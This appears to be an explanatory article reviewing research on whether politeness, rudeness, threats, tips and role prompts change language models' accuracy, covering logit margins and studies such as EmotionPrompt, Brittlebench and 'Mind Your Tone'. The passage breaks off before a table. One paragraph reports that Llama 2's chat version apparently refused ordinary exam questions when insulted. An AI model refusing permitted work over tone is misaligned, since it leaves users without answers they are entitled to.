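# Do polite or role-framed prompts change what a language model answers, and can the reason be found inside it?

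## How can words around a question change a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, and it often contains more than the task. People write "please", insult the program, promise it a tip or open with "you are an experienced cardiologist". These words don't change the task, and together they form the frame around the question. Users and researchers disagree about whether a frame improves the answer. The way these programs produce text explains how a frame could change it.

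### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum over all tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

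The software then picks one token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable, here "all". Chatbots more often sample, choosing at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Before applying softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%. At 0.1 it reaches 95%, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, so a single different token near the start of a reply can change the rest of it.

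The scores depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, they continue training on instructions paired with correct responses. Finally, in preference alignment, they use pairs of replies, in which a person has usually marked the better one, and train the model to make the better kind more likely. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online course on training with human feedback, adds reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check.

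Pretraining gives some reason to expect that tone affects a model's answers. Polite and abusive questions on the web probably tend to get different replies, and the weights of a model that predicts web text well will reflect that difference. Later training on helpful replies may weaken the link between tone and reply, or add new links. This isn't enough to predict the size of the effect, or even its direction.

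A model's weights don't change after training ends. A prompt changes only the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that input. A "please" in one conversation therefore doesn't by itself change the model for the next one.

### No separate channel for courtesy

A chat looks like a series of separate messages on screen, but the model receives what Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, calls "just a sequence of tokens". The markers that show who is speaking are part of that sequence. The system prompt comes first, before any polite words from the user. It is a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the developer and that the user may never see. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025), which Jurafsky and Martin quote, is 1,700 words long and includes directions on tone, such as staying warm in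 casual or emotional conversations.

A chatbot processes polite words and role descriptions together with the question, with no earlier step that separates them. Nearly all current chatbots use transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. The course chapter *Transformers* describes attention as a learned weighted average that brings information from other tokens into each token. In chat models, this information flows from earlier tokens to later ones. Words like "please" and "cardiologist" therefore enter the same averages as the words of the question before the model scores the first token of its reply. Training may give the polite words very little weight, but nothing in the design sets that weight to zero.

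### Kinds of frame, and what they might change

Experiments on the subject use four kinds of frame:

- Tone frames place the request somewhere on a scale from flattering through polite and neutral to rude and threatening.
- Incentive frames attach a consequence to the answer: a tip, a punishment, an appeal to how much depends on it.
- Role frames, or personas, state who the model is to be.
- Claimed roles state who the user is, as in "I am a nurse".

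These kinds of framing overlap. A threat, for example, is both rude and an incentive. A user's claimed role can also change the task itself, not just the wording around it, because a nurse and a ten-year-old need different explanations.

Any of these might change which answer the model picks, its average accuracy over many questions, the style of the reply, or its length (which affects the bill, because providers commonly charge by the token). One can change without the others. In an example from Hugging Face, a system prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply is full of "matey" and "me hearties", but it gives the correct answer, which is none. Single answers can also change while accuracy stays the same. If a frame turns five right answers in a hundred wrong and five wrong ones right, ten answers have changed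 but the score is the same.

### Why near-ties flip

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a logit of 2.0 and B with a logit of 1.9. Softmax gives A a probability of 52.5%. If a frame adds 0.2 to B's logit, A's probability falls to 47.5%, and greedy decoding picks B instead. On another question, A's logit is 4.0 higher than B's. Adding 0.2 to B's logit there lowers A's probability only from 98.2% to 97.8%, so the answer stays the same.

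With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, the logit margin. For a margin m, the leading answer has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−m)). That curve is steepest at m = 0, where a small push d moves the probability by about d/4, and it flattens as the margin grows. So if a frame pushes every question by a similar small amount, it should mostly flip questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Asking the first question once with the frame and once without it won't reliably show the effect, because each answer is sampled at random and the frame changes only five answers in a hundred.

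Under greedy decoding, the top token changes if and only if some competitor gains more on it than the original gap between the two (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026). The paper is about rounding. Running the same model with the same prompt at a different numerical precision typically shifts the logits by about 0.026, which is enough to swap tokens that are nearly tied.

Most of the direct evidence on margins and added text comes from models that take images as well as text. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated Wikipedia passage in the prompt. The larger the original margin, the less often the answer flipped, as expected from the arithmetic.

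The passage rescaled the margin as well as shifting it. If m is the old margin in favour of "yes", the new margin was close to a·m + b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), on a test of whether an object appears in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the added text roughly halved each margin and then moved it towards "no". By that formula, a "yes" with a margin of 4.0 would drop to 1.15, and its probability would fall from 98% to 76%. Greedy decoding would still give "yes", but sampling would now give "no" about one time in four. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention is the reason: its weights sum to one, so adding tokens leaves less weight for the old ones. An encyclopedia passage is much longer than a "please", and the figure of 0.55 should not carry over to courtesies. Still, adding a single sentence that introduced the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image" raised the share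 of flipped answers in Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), on the same test, from 2.6% to 11.6%.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found the same link between uncertainty and flipping in a medical model that answers questions about images. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the possible answers. When a question whose answer flipped under rewording was paired with one whose answer didn't, the question that flipped had the higher initial entropy in 82% of pairs.

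One flipped answer is no evidence that a frame had an effect, because near-ties can flip even when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used a language model to judge replies, then repeated the judging with nothing changed. Where the judge had shown no preference, 43.4% of the verdicts changed on the rerun, compared with about 5% at the two widest margins of preference.

### How much do harmless changes matter?

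Models' answers can change with wording and layout that should make no difference, and polite phrases and roles are a special case of this. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting details such as colons, spaces, capitals and list labels. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and compared the best with the worst. The median gap in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gaps, with LLaMA-2-13B, reached 76. In a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" changed accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a larger search over 320 formats.

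These results don't give a general rule for choosing a format. A format that worked well for one model often did badly with another. When Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), using twelve phrasings of each. One common automatic scoring method ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities of the answer options. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across phrasings under this method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to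 half a point when the researchers had a second language model check whether the written replies matched the correct answer.

This is a serious objection to the dramatic figures, including those of Sclar and colleagues, who ranked option probabilities for most models and, for GPT-3.5, checked whether the output began with the expected text. It is a weaker objection to the claim that single answers change. Hua and colleagues found stable averages, but the marks on many individual questions still changed with the phrasing. When people checked the answers to a sample of 300 questions, 73% of the questions got the same mark under all twelve phrasings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did.

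Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, asked whether larger and newer models still have this problem. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing, dropped words | Characters added at both ends | Persona, emotional phrase or explanatory rewording | Plain paraphrase |
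|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Models are still sensitive to wording, though these figures probably overstate the effect an ordinary user would see. Each figure comes from the worst of several changes, the typo setting gave every word an even chance of damage, and each condition was run only once, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from chance variation. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. It lost oddly similar amounts across different kinds of change, with drops of 4.0 points for a persona, 4.1 for an emotional phrase, and 4.6 to 5.7 for plain paraphrases. This similarity may be due as much to the test set-up as to the meaning of the added words. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. With it, Claude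 Opus 4.5's average loss under the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

In *Brittlebench*, adding a persona lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.0 point and adding an emotional phrase lowered it by 0.6, while adding five blank spaces at each end of the prompt raised it by 1.5. A study that credits "please" with a gain of a point or two therefore has to show that adding a few spaces would not have raised the score as much.

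## Where do the popular tips come from, and do threats, bribes and encouragement work?

Most of the popular advice on how to address a chatbot dates from 2023 to 2025 and came from offhand remarks, informal tests and experiments on models that are now old. People are also polite to chatbots for reasons unrelated to getting better answers, and polls show how common those reasons are.

### Why people are polite to chatbots

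Polls disagree widely on how many people say "please" to a chatbot, probably because they ask different people different questions. Moore's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (2026) gives the 70% figure for November 2026. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports a similar figure for July 2025, when 67% of British adults who use AI tools said they were polite "always" or "sometimes". That same summer, YouGov polled over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and KnowTechie reported that 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you". The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 55.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025).

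The lowest and highest poll figures are further apart. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reported that 23% of 1,500 UK adults polled by the card retailer Moonpig said they thanked AI tools for answering. In March 2026, Talker Research got 86% from 2,000 American office workers who had used AI, but only 27% said the words every time. A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, according to a report covered in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026).

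Far fewer people expect courtesy to get them a better response. In the Ipsos poll, 36% thought it made a helpful reply more likely, 32% thought it brought more detail, and 30% thought it improved accuracy. An early 2025 survey in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* asked polite American users for their reasons. 82% said it was simply nice to be polite, and the other 18% wanted to be on the safe side in case of an AI uprising. These two groups add up to 100%, so the survey recorded no one whose reason was to get a better answer.

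People also have reasons of habit and self-respect to be polite to AI. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle calls such politeness a sign of self-respect. She worries that people who get used to ordering a machine about will treat other people the same way. An office worker in the Talker Research poll had the same fear about being rude "even to a robot".

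A user of the social network X wondered how much OpenAI had lost in electricity because people say "please" and "thank you". In a much-repeated reply, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Tens of millions of dollars well spent—you never know." Entrepreneur's *Saying ‘Please’ and ‘Thank You’ to ChatGPT Costs OpenAI ‘Tens of Millions’* treated this as confirmation of the cost, while Windows Central, which dates the reply to 16 April 2025, called it a joke. Altman gave no calculation and didn't claim that courtesy improves answers.

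The only estimate to compare with Altman's figure comes from researchers at the United Nations University. They calculated that dropping unnecessary pleasantries would save 87 to 98 gigawatt hours a year, according to GMX's *Being polite to chatbots is a waste of energy*. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $9 million to $10 million. Altman's joking figure of "tens of millions" is therefore roughly the right size, though perhaps somewhat high.

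Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went further in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models. The rules, in force since 12 November, ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", but only in extreme cases where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported. Ordinary frustration and model testing remain allowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the rule with the company's interest in whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The rule does not concern accuracy, so it is not evidence that rude prompts get worse answers.

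### Advice about getting better answers

Some experts recommend courtesy for its results. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American in 2024 that "please" marks the words after it as a request, which makes it easier for the model to determine how to respond. He also suggested that polite wording could steer a model towards more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of its training text. He offered this as an explanation, not as a test. Kurtis Beavers, a design manager at Microsoft, made the narrower claim that etiquette "helps generate respectful, collaborative outputs", as quoted in 10play's *OpenAI CEO Says Users Saying 'Please & Thank You' Costs It Millions*.

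The best-known advice in favour of threats comes from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who made the remark in passing during a live interview in Miami on 20 May 2025 (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s Interview at All-In Live from Miami*). An interviewer said that he gets "sassy" with Google's Gemini and that it seemed to work. Brin replied that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for example with physical violence, and that people don't talk about it much because it feels weird. He introduced another example, kidnapping, with the word "historically", so he may have had older models in mind. He cited no experiments or figures.

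The advice to offer a tip has a slightly better source. In December 2023 an X user called thebes informally tested how tips affected the length of ChatGPT's replies, as described in Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*. Compared with the baseline, replies were 6% longer when the prompt offered $20, 11% longer when it offered $200, and 2% shorter when it said there would be no tip. The test did not measure accuracy.

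Soon afterwards, researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI published 26 "principles" for writing prompts, tested on LLaMA models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their advice includes offering a tip, warning the model that it "will be penalized", leaving out "please" and "thank you", and assigning the model a role, which AI companies also recommend. Search Engine Journal highlighted an improvement of 45% from offering a tip and 5% from leaving out the polite phrases.

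Both figures come from small samples. The researchers compared responses to 20 questions for each principle, with one response per question. Each question counts for 5%, so a single lucky reply could account for the whole advantage of being blunt. The 45% is too large for one reply to explain, but part of it may also be chance.

### The experiments behind the encouraging phrases

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) popularized emotional appeals to language models in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Drawing on psychology, they wrote eleven sentences to add after a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career". They called the method EmotionPrompt and tested it on six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, BLOOM, Llama 2, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The tests were 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from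 BIG-Bench.

Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8% on the first collection and 115% on the second, but their average improvements over the six models are much smaller.

| Test | No added phrase | Average of the eleven phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, with five worked examples in the prompt | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
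| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

A user who picked one of the phrases at random would have gained a third of a point on the first test. Three of the six models did worse on that test, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. The second row is better evidence for the method, because all six models improved when the prompt also contained worked examples.

On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert performance. Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 1.56, a 26-fold increase that still left it close to guessing. Relative gains from such low scores can be very large, which may partly explain the 115%.

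The last column has a different weakness because Li and colleagues picked the best phrase after seeing the scores. If all eleven phrases were useless and chance alone spread their scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be on average 1.59 standard deviations, or 3.2 points, above the mean. In the first row of the table, the difference between the best phrase and a typical one is 3.3 points. The chance variation may have been smaller than two points, but only a test on new questions could settle whether the winning phrase is really better.

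Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's replies to open-ended tasks. Ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility were on average 10.9% higher with the emotional phrases. These ratings measure how good the replies seemed to readers, which the accuracy scores don't measure. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effects varied by task, model and emotion.

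A language model wrote the tip "Take a deep breath". In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used one model to write instructions and another to try them out on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. At each step, the writing model received earlier instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and proposed up to eight new ones. The process ended when the scores stopped improving or after a set number of steps.

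These were the results for PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023:

| Instruction | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |
| "Break this down." | 79.9 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 |
| None | 34.0 |

The phrase beat the standard one by more than eight points, but the mention of a deep breath probably contributed little to the gain. "Break this down" contains no encouragement and did almost as well. Both phrases ask the model to divide the problem into parts. The version of PaLM 2-L that solved the problems had no instruction tuning, only pretraining, which may be why it did so badly with no phrase at all. Today's chatbots usually work through a maths problem without being told to, so such a phrase helps them less.

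A search of this kind keeps the phrase that scores highest with one model on one set of problems. That phrase may suit a quirk of the model's weights, so it may not work as well with another model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best prompt can depend on the model and the task, though they found their phrases also helped on other maths benchmarks.

*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the search with five other models, and in three of them the phrase it found did worse than "Let's think step by step". For the small Llama 2 7B, the search produced "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with school arithmetic but scored 29.8%, against 24.3% for "Let's think step by step". The search produced the same phrase for the much larger Llama 2 70B, where it scored 28.0% against 39.4%. Part of the reason for the poor results may be that small models are bad at writing instructions.

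The odd Star Trek prompt comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024), which began by testing handwritten encouragement. Battle and Gollapudi combined five openings, three task descriptions and four closings into 60 system prompts. One opening was "You are as smart as ChatGPT", another was "You are an expert mathematician", and one was blank. They tested each prompt with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, on GSM8K problems and three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B.

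Encouragement helped in most cases, but the best choice differed between models. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2 70B did best with no system prompt at all. Battle and Gollapudi then used an automatic search to write prompts, which generally beat the handwritten ones. The search's prompt for Llama 2 70B presented the maths problem as a Star Trek mission and included a captain's log. Nobody knows why that wording worked, and because it was found using one model and a small set of maths problems, it may not help elsewhere.

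### A direct test of threats and tips

Studies of politeness, including those from Penn State, sometimes include threatening or flattering tones. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and rewards on their own and examined Brin's remark, among other claims. They used five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025.

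Each model answered every question with no added frame and with eight different ones:

- three short threats, to kick a puppy, to punch the model and to report it to HR
- an email warning that the model faces shutdown and replacement unless it gets the question right in all of 100 trials
- tips of a thousand dollars and of a trillion dollars
- the EmotionPrompt sentence about the user's career
- a long story in which the model is an expert who needs money for their mother's cancer treatment, has a predecessor who "was killed" for careless work, and will earn a billion dollars for doing well.

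Meincke and colleagues used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 100 ten-option engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They ran each question 25 times under every condition at a temperature of 1.0. For each model and condition, this produced 4,950 answers on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro, a much larger sample than one reply to each of 20 questions. Every prompt, including the baseline, told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline was slightly flattering.

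The frames made little difference overall. Testing eight frames on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two per benchmark at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real. But those on GPQA Diamond were small. One of the clearest was a 4.0-point gap between the baseline and the career sentence in Gemini 2.0 Flash (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.5).

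Of the 15 significant differences, 14 came from the two Gemini models and one from o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had none. These results are evidence against Brin's statement that "all models" respond to threats. They don't bear on the earlier finding that tips lengthen replies, because Meincke and colleagues measured accuracy, not length.

The largest gain came from the story about the mother's cancer, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 points. No other model improved nearly as much. The story combines an expert role, an emotional appeal, something like a death threat, and a bribe. It also includes a sensible instruction to do the task fully and without extraneous changes. Testing the whole story can't show which part helped. Meincke and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of one model and recommend simple, clear instructions instead.

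The shutdown email lowered scores the most. Both Gemini models scored sharply lower with it on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse on GPQA Diamond. Meincke and colleagues read Gemini 1.5 Flash's replies and found that the model had responded to the email instead of answering the question. A friendly email might have had the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that a threat makes a model worse at science.

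Accuracy changed much more on individual questions than on average. On GPQA Diamond, a frame raised accuracy on a single question by as much as 36 points and lowered it by as much as 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest drop was 35. Chance can produce swings of that size, so they are not good evidence that the right threat would help with a particular question.

If a model that gets a question right half the time answers it 25 times, then another 25 times with the same prompt, its second score will be at least 36 points higher than its first in about one of every 130 such pairs. For each model, the GPQA Diamond test compared answers to 198 questions with and without each of eight frames, for a total of 1,584 comparisons. Many of those questions must have been too easy or too hard for the model's score to vary so much. But if the model had close to a 50% chance of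 answering even a fifth of them correctly, we would expect two or three increases of at least 36 points per model even if the frames had no effect. This would also explain why Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions a given frame would help.

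## Does politeness or rudeness make answers more accurate?

Experiments on ordinary courtesy and rudeness have produced conflicting results. In one early experiment, the rudest prompts usually scored worst. In a later one they scored best, but most of the advantage disappeared when the same team repeated the test a few months later. The differences are typically one or two percentage points. Large ones come from a few models, and mostly from prompts with abuse, threats or heavy flattery.

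### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues wrote the same instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them to check the order. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, and one model specialised for each language: Llama 2 70B for English, ChatGLM3-6B for Chinese and Swallow-70B for Japanese.

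The level 8 English prompt began "Could you please answer the question below?" and added that the model didn't need to give reasons. The level 4 prompt was a plain "Answer the question down below." The level 1 prompt called the model "you scum bag" and ended "you know what will happen if I see any reasons". The rudest Chinese and Japanese prompts also combined abuse with a threat.

The multiple-choice questions came from large exam collections. The English one, MMLU, covers 57 subjects from elementary maths to professional law. C-Eval is a Chinese equivalent, and Yin and colleagues built a Japanese version, JMMLU. Each model answered more than 5,000 questions at every politeness level.

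| Test | Model | Lowest and highest score, levels 2 to 8 | Score at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | GPT-3.5 | 57.1–60.0 | 51.9 |
| MMLU (English) | GPT-4 | 73.9–79.1 | 76.5 |
| MMLU (English) | Llama 2 70B | 49.0–55.3 | 28.4 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | GPT-3.5 | 20.9–23.4 | 19.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | GPT-4 | 29.7–30.6 | 29.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | ChatGLM3-6B | 19.4–21.5 | 20.7 |
| JMMLU (Japanese) | GPT-3.5 | 49.7–52.0 | 44.8 |
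| JMMLU (Japanese) | GPT-4 | 72.0–73.6 | 71.2 |
| JMMLU (Japanese) | Swallow-70B | 37.4–39.3 | 33.3 |

The Chinese scores look low because the marking covered only part of the test, so even perfect answers would have scored below 100.

Six of the nine scores at level 1 were lower than any score the same model got at the other levels. Politeness mattered much less among those other levels, where seven of the nine score ranges were under three points wide. The best level depended on the language. GPT-3.5 did best at level 8 in English, level 5 in Chinese and level 2 in Japanese, where level 2 is a blunt command.

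Llama 2's fall to 28% is the most striking result, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The model probably kept its knowledge of law and chemistry but may have refused to answer some exam questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. It often refused at level 1 in another part of the study, where Yin and colleagues asked models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

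Results from the untuned version of Llama 2 70B, which had only pretraining, fit this explanation. It lost 3.5 points between levels 8 and 1, while the chat version lost 26.7. Most of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from the later training, which is also where chat models learn to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model needed slightly different prompts.

GPT-4's English scores are harder to explain by politeness. Its best and worst results came from neighbouring levels, 79.1% at level 4 and 73.9% at level 3. The level 3 prompt is stern but contains no insult ("You are required to answer the question down below"), yet it scored lower than the prompt containing "scum bag". With 5,700 questions, a five-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, so something in the wording probably mattered. The cause may have been the odd phrasing of the next sentence, which told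 the model to "follow the order and provide the number of the answer".

### "Please" against "I order you"

A year later, the Wharton team that went on to test threats and tips made a much smaller change to the prompt. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) began each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each answered every version 100 times, which gave 19,800 answers per prompt for each model.

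They then counted how many questions each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Across the two models and three thresholds, five of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order you" showed no significant difference. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini answered 13 more of the 198 questions correctly in at least 51 runs when the prompt said "please", a gain of 6.6 percentage points. At the same threshold, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with "I order you", though that could be chance.

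An instruction about the answer's format had a clearer effect. Without it, the share of questions the model got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

Accuracy on individual questions changed far more than overall accuracy. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "please", and another 63 points more often with "I order you". Chance is a poor explanation for these swings. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, and the runs are independent, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 7 points. A swing of 61 points is more than eight times that. Chance could, however, explain the swings in the same team's later test of threats, which had only 25 runs per question.

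So the wording almost certainly changed those answers, but politeness may not be the reason. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so if a small change in wording switches the model between two almost equally likely answers, most of the 100 runs will repeat the switch. Two equally polite wordings might produce answers that differ just as much.

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out over the 198 questions, as they would if the wording's effect on the answers were unrelated to which answer was correct. A user with one hard question therefore can't tell beforehand whether "please" will help.

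### The 50-question study that favoured rudeness

The claim that rudeness improves answers owes much of its popularity to a short paper from Penn State. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web and compiles reports, to produce 50 multiple-choice questions on maths, science and history, together with the answers. They made five versions of each question by adding different openings:

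- very polite, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?"
- polite, such as "Please answer the following question"
- neutral, with no opening at all
- rude, such as "If you're not completely clueless, answer this"
- very rude, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

GPT-4o answered all 250 prompts ten times. Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, and the last column of the table shows those results.

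| Tone | Average accuracy, 2025 paper (%) | Lowest and highest of the ten runs (%) | Average accuracy, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 80–82 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 80–82 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 82–84 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 82–84 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82–86 | 82.6 |

In the 2025 results, accuracy rises at every step from very polite to very rude, but the total rise is 4 points, or two questions on a 50-question test. The very rude prompts also contained some polite wording, because every prompt began with the same standard instructions, which included "Please answer this multiple-choice question" and came before insults such as "You poor creature".

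This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. Dobariya and Kumar point out that their rudest wording is much milder than "you scum bag". They also note that, outside level 1, the earlier study's English scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B stay within narrow ranges and don't rise or fall steadily with politeness. Mild insults and violent abuse may have different effects.

### The same team's larger test

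In the February 2026 rerun, the lead of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, and neutral prompts dropped from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. According to the team's significance tests, very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones in the first experiment but better in the second, even though both used the same questions and a model of the same name. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two experiments. Ten runs over the same 50 questions may also be too little data to support either conclusion.

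*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title, reports the rerun and adds three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model from 2025, got 84% of the 50 questions right with neutral prompts, 90% with very polite ones and 92% with very rude ones. The largest gap between tones was four questions. The model gave effectively the same answers in all ten runs, so the repeats added no information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano scored above 97% whatever the tone, so the test was too easy to show much about how tone affects them.

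For a harder and broader test, Dobariya and Kumar used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects. They also added two more extreme tones. The sycophantic prompts told the model things like "you are never wrong", and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 2 points, from 79.3% with threats to 81.3% with neutral prompts. Tone had seemed to have no effect on GPT-5-nano on the easy questions, but here its accuracy varied by 11 points, and it also did best with neutral prompts and worst with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by 1.3 points, but it did best with threats and worst with neutral prompts.

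Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the widest spread in accuracy, 12.5 points between its best and worst tones. Both extremes of tone lowered its accuracy compared with neutral prompts, flattery by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and strong insults by 3.9. Polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts each raised it by about 2 points, though those gains could be due to chance.

The length of the opening may be part of the reason. One of the flattering openings is 31 words long, the polite "Please answer the following question" is five, and the neutral prompt has no opening. The experiments with Wikipedia passages found that even extra text with no emotional content can weaken a model's preference for an answer. But length can't explain everything, because the threat to destroy the model is only 11 words.

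Dobariya and Kumar also looked for subjects in which tone mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied most with tone in professional law, formal logic, and high school physics, macroeconomics and mathematics, by 18 to 23 points. Each subject had only ten questions, so this is a difference of about two questions. They acknowledge that such small groups provide weak evidence.

### The ranking changes with step-by-step reasoning

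In July 2026 the same researchers published *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), which studied how tone affects the cost of replies and also recorded accuracy. They gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions in seven tones. The system prompt told the models to show their reasoning step by step before choosing an answer, whereas in the May study they had to reply with a single letter. The researchers also wrote new openings of 18 to 25 words for all seven tones, including neutral.

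Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in the May study, followed by the accuracy in the July study, in per cent.

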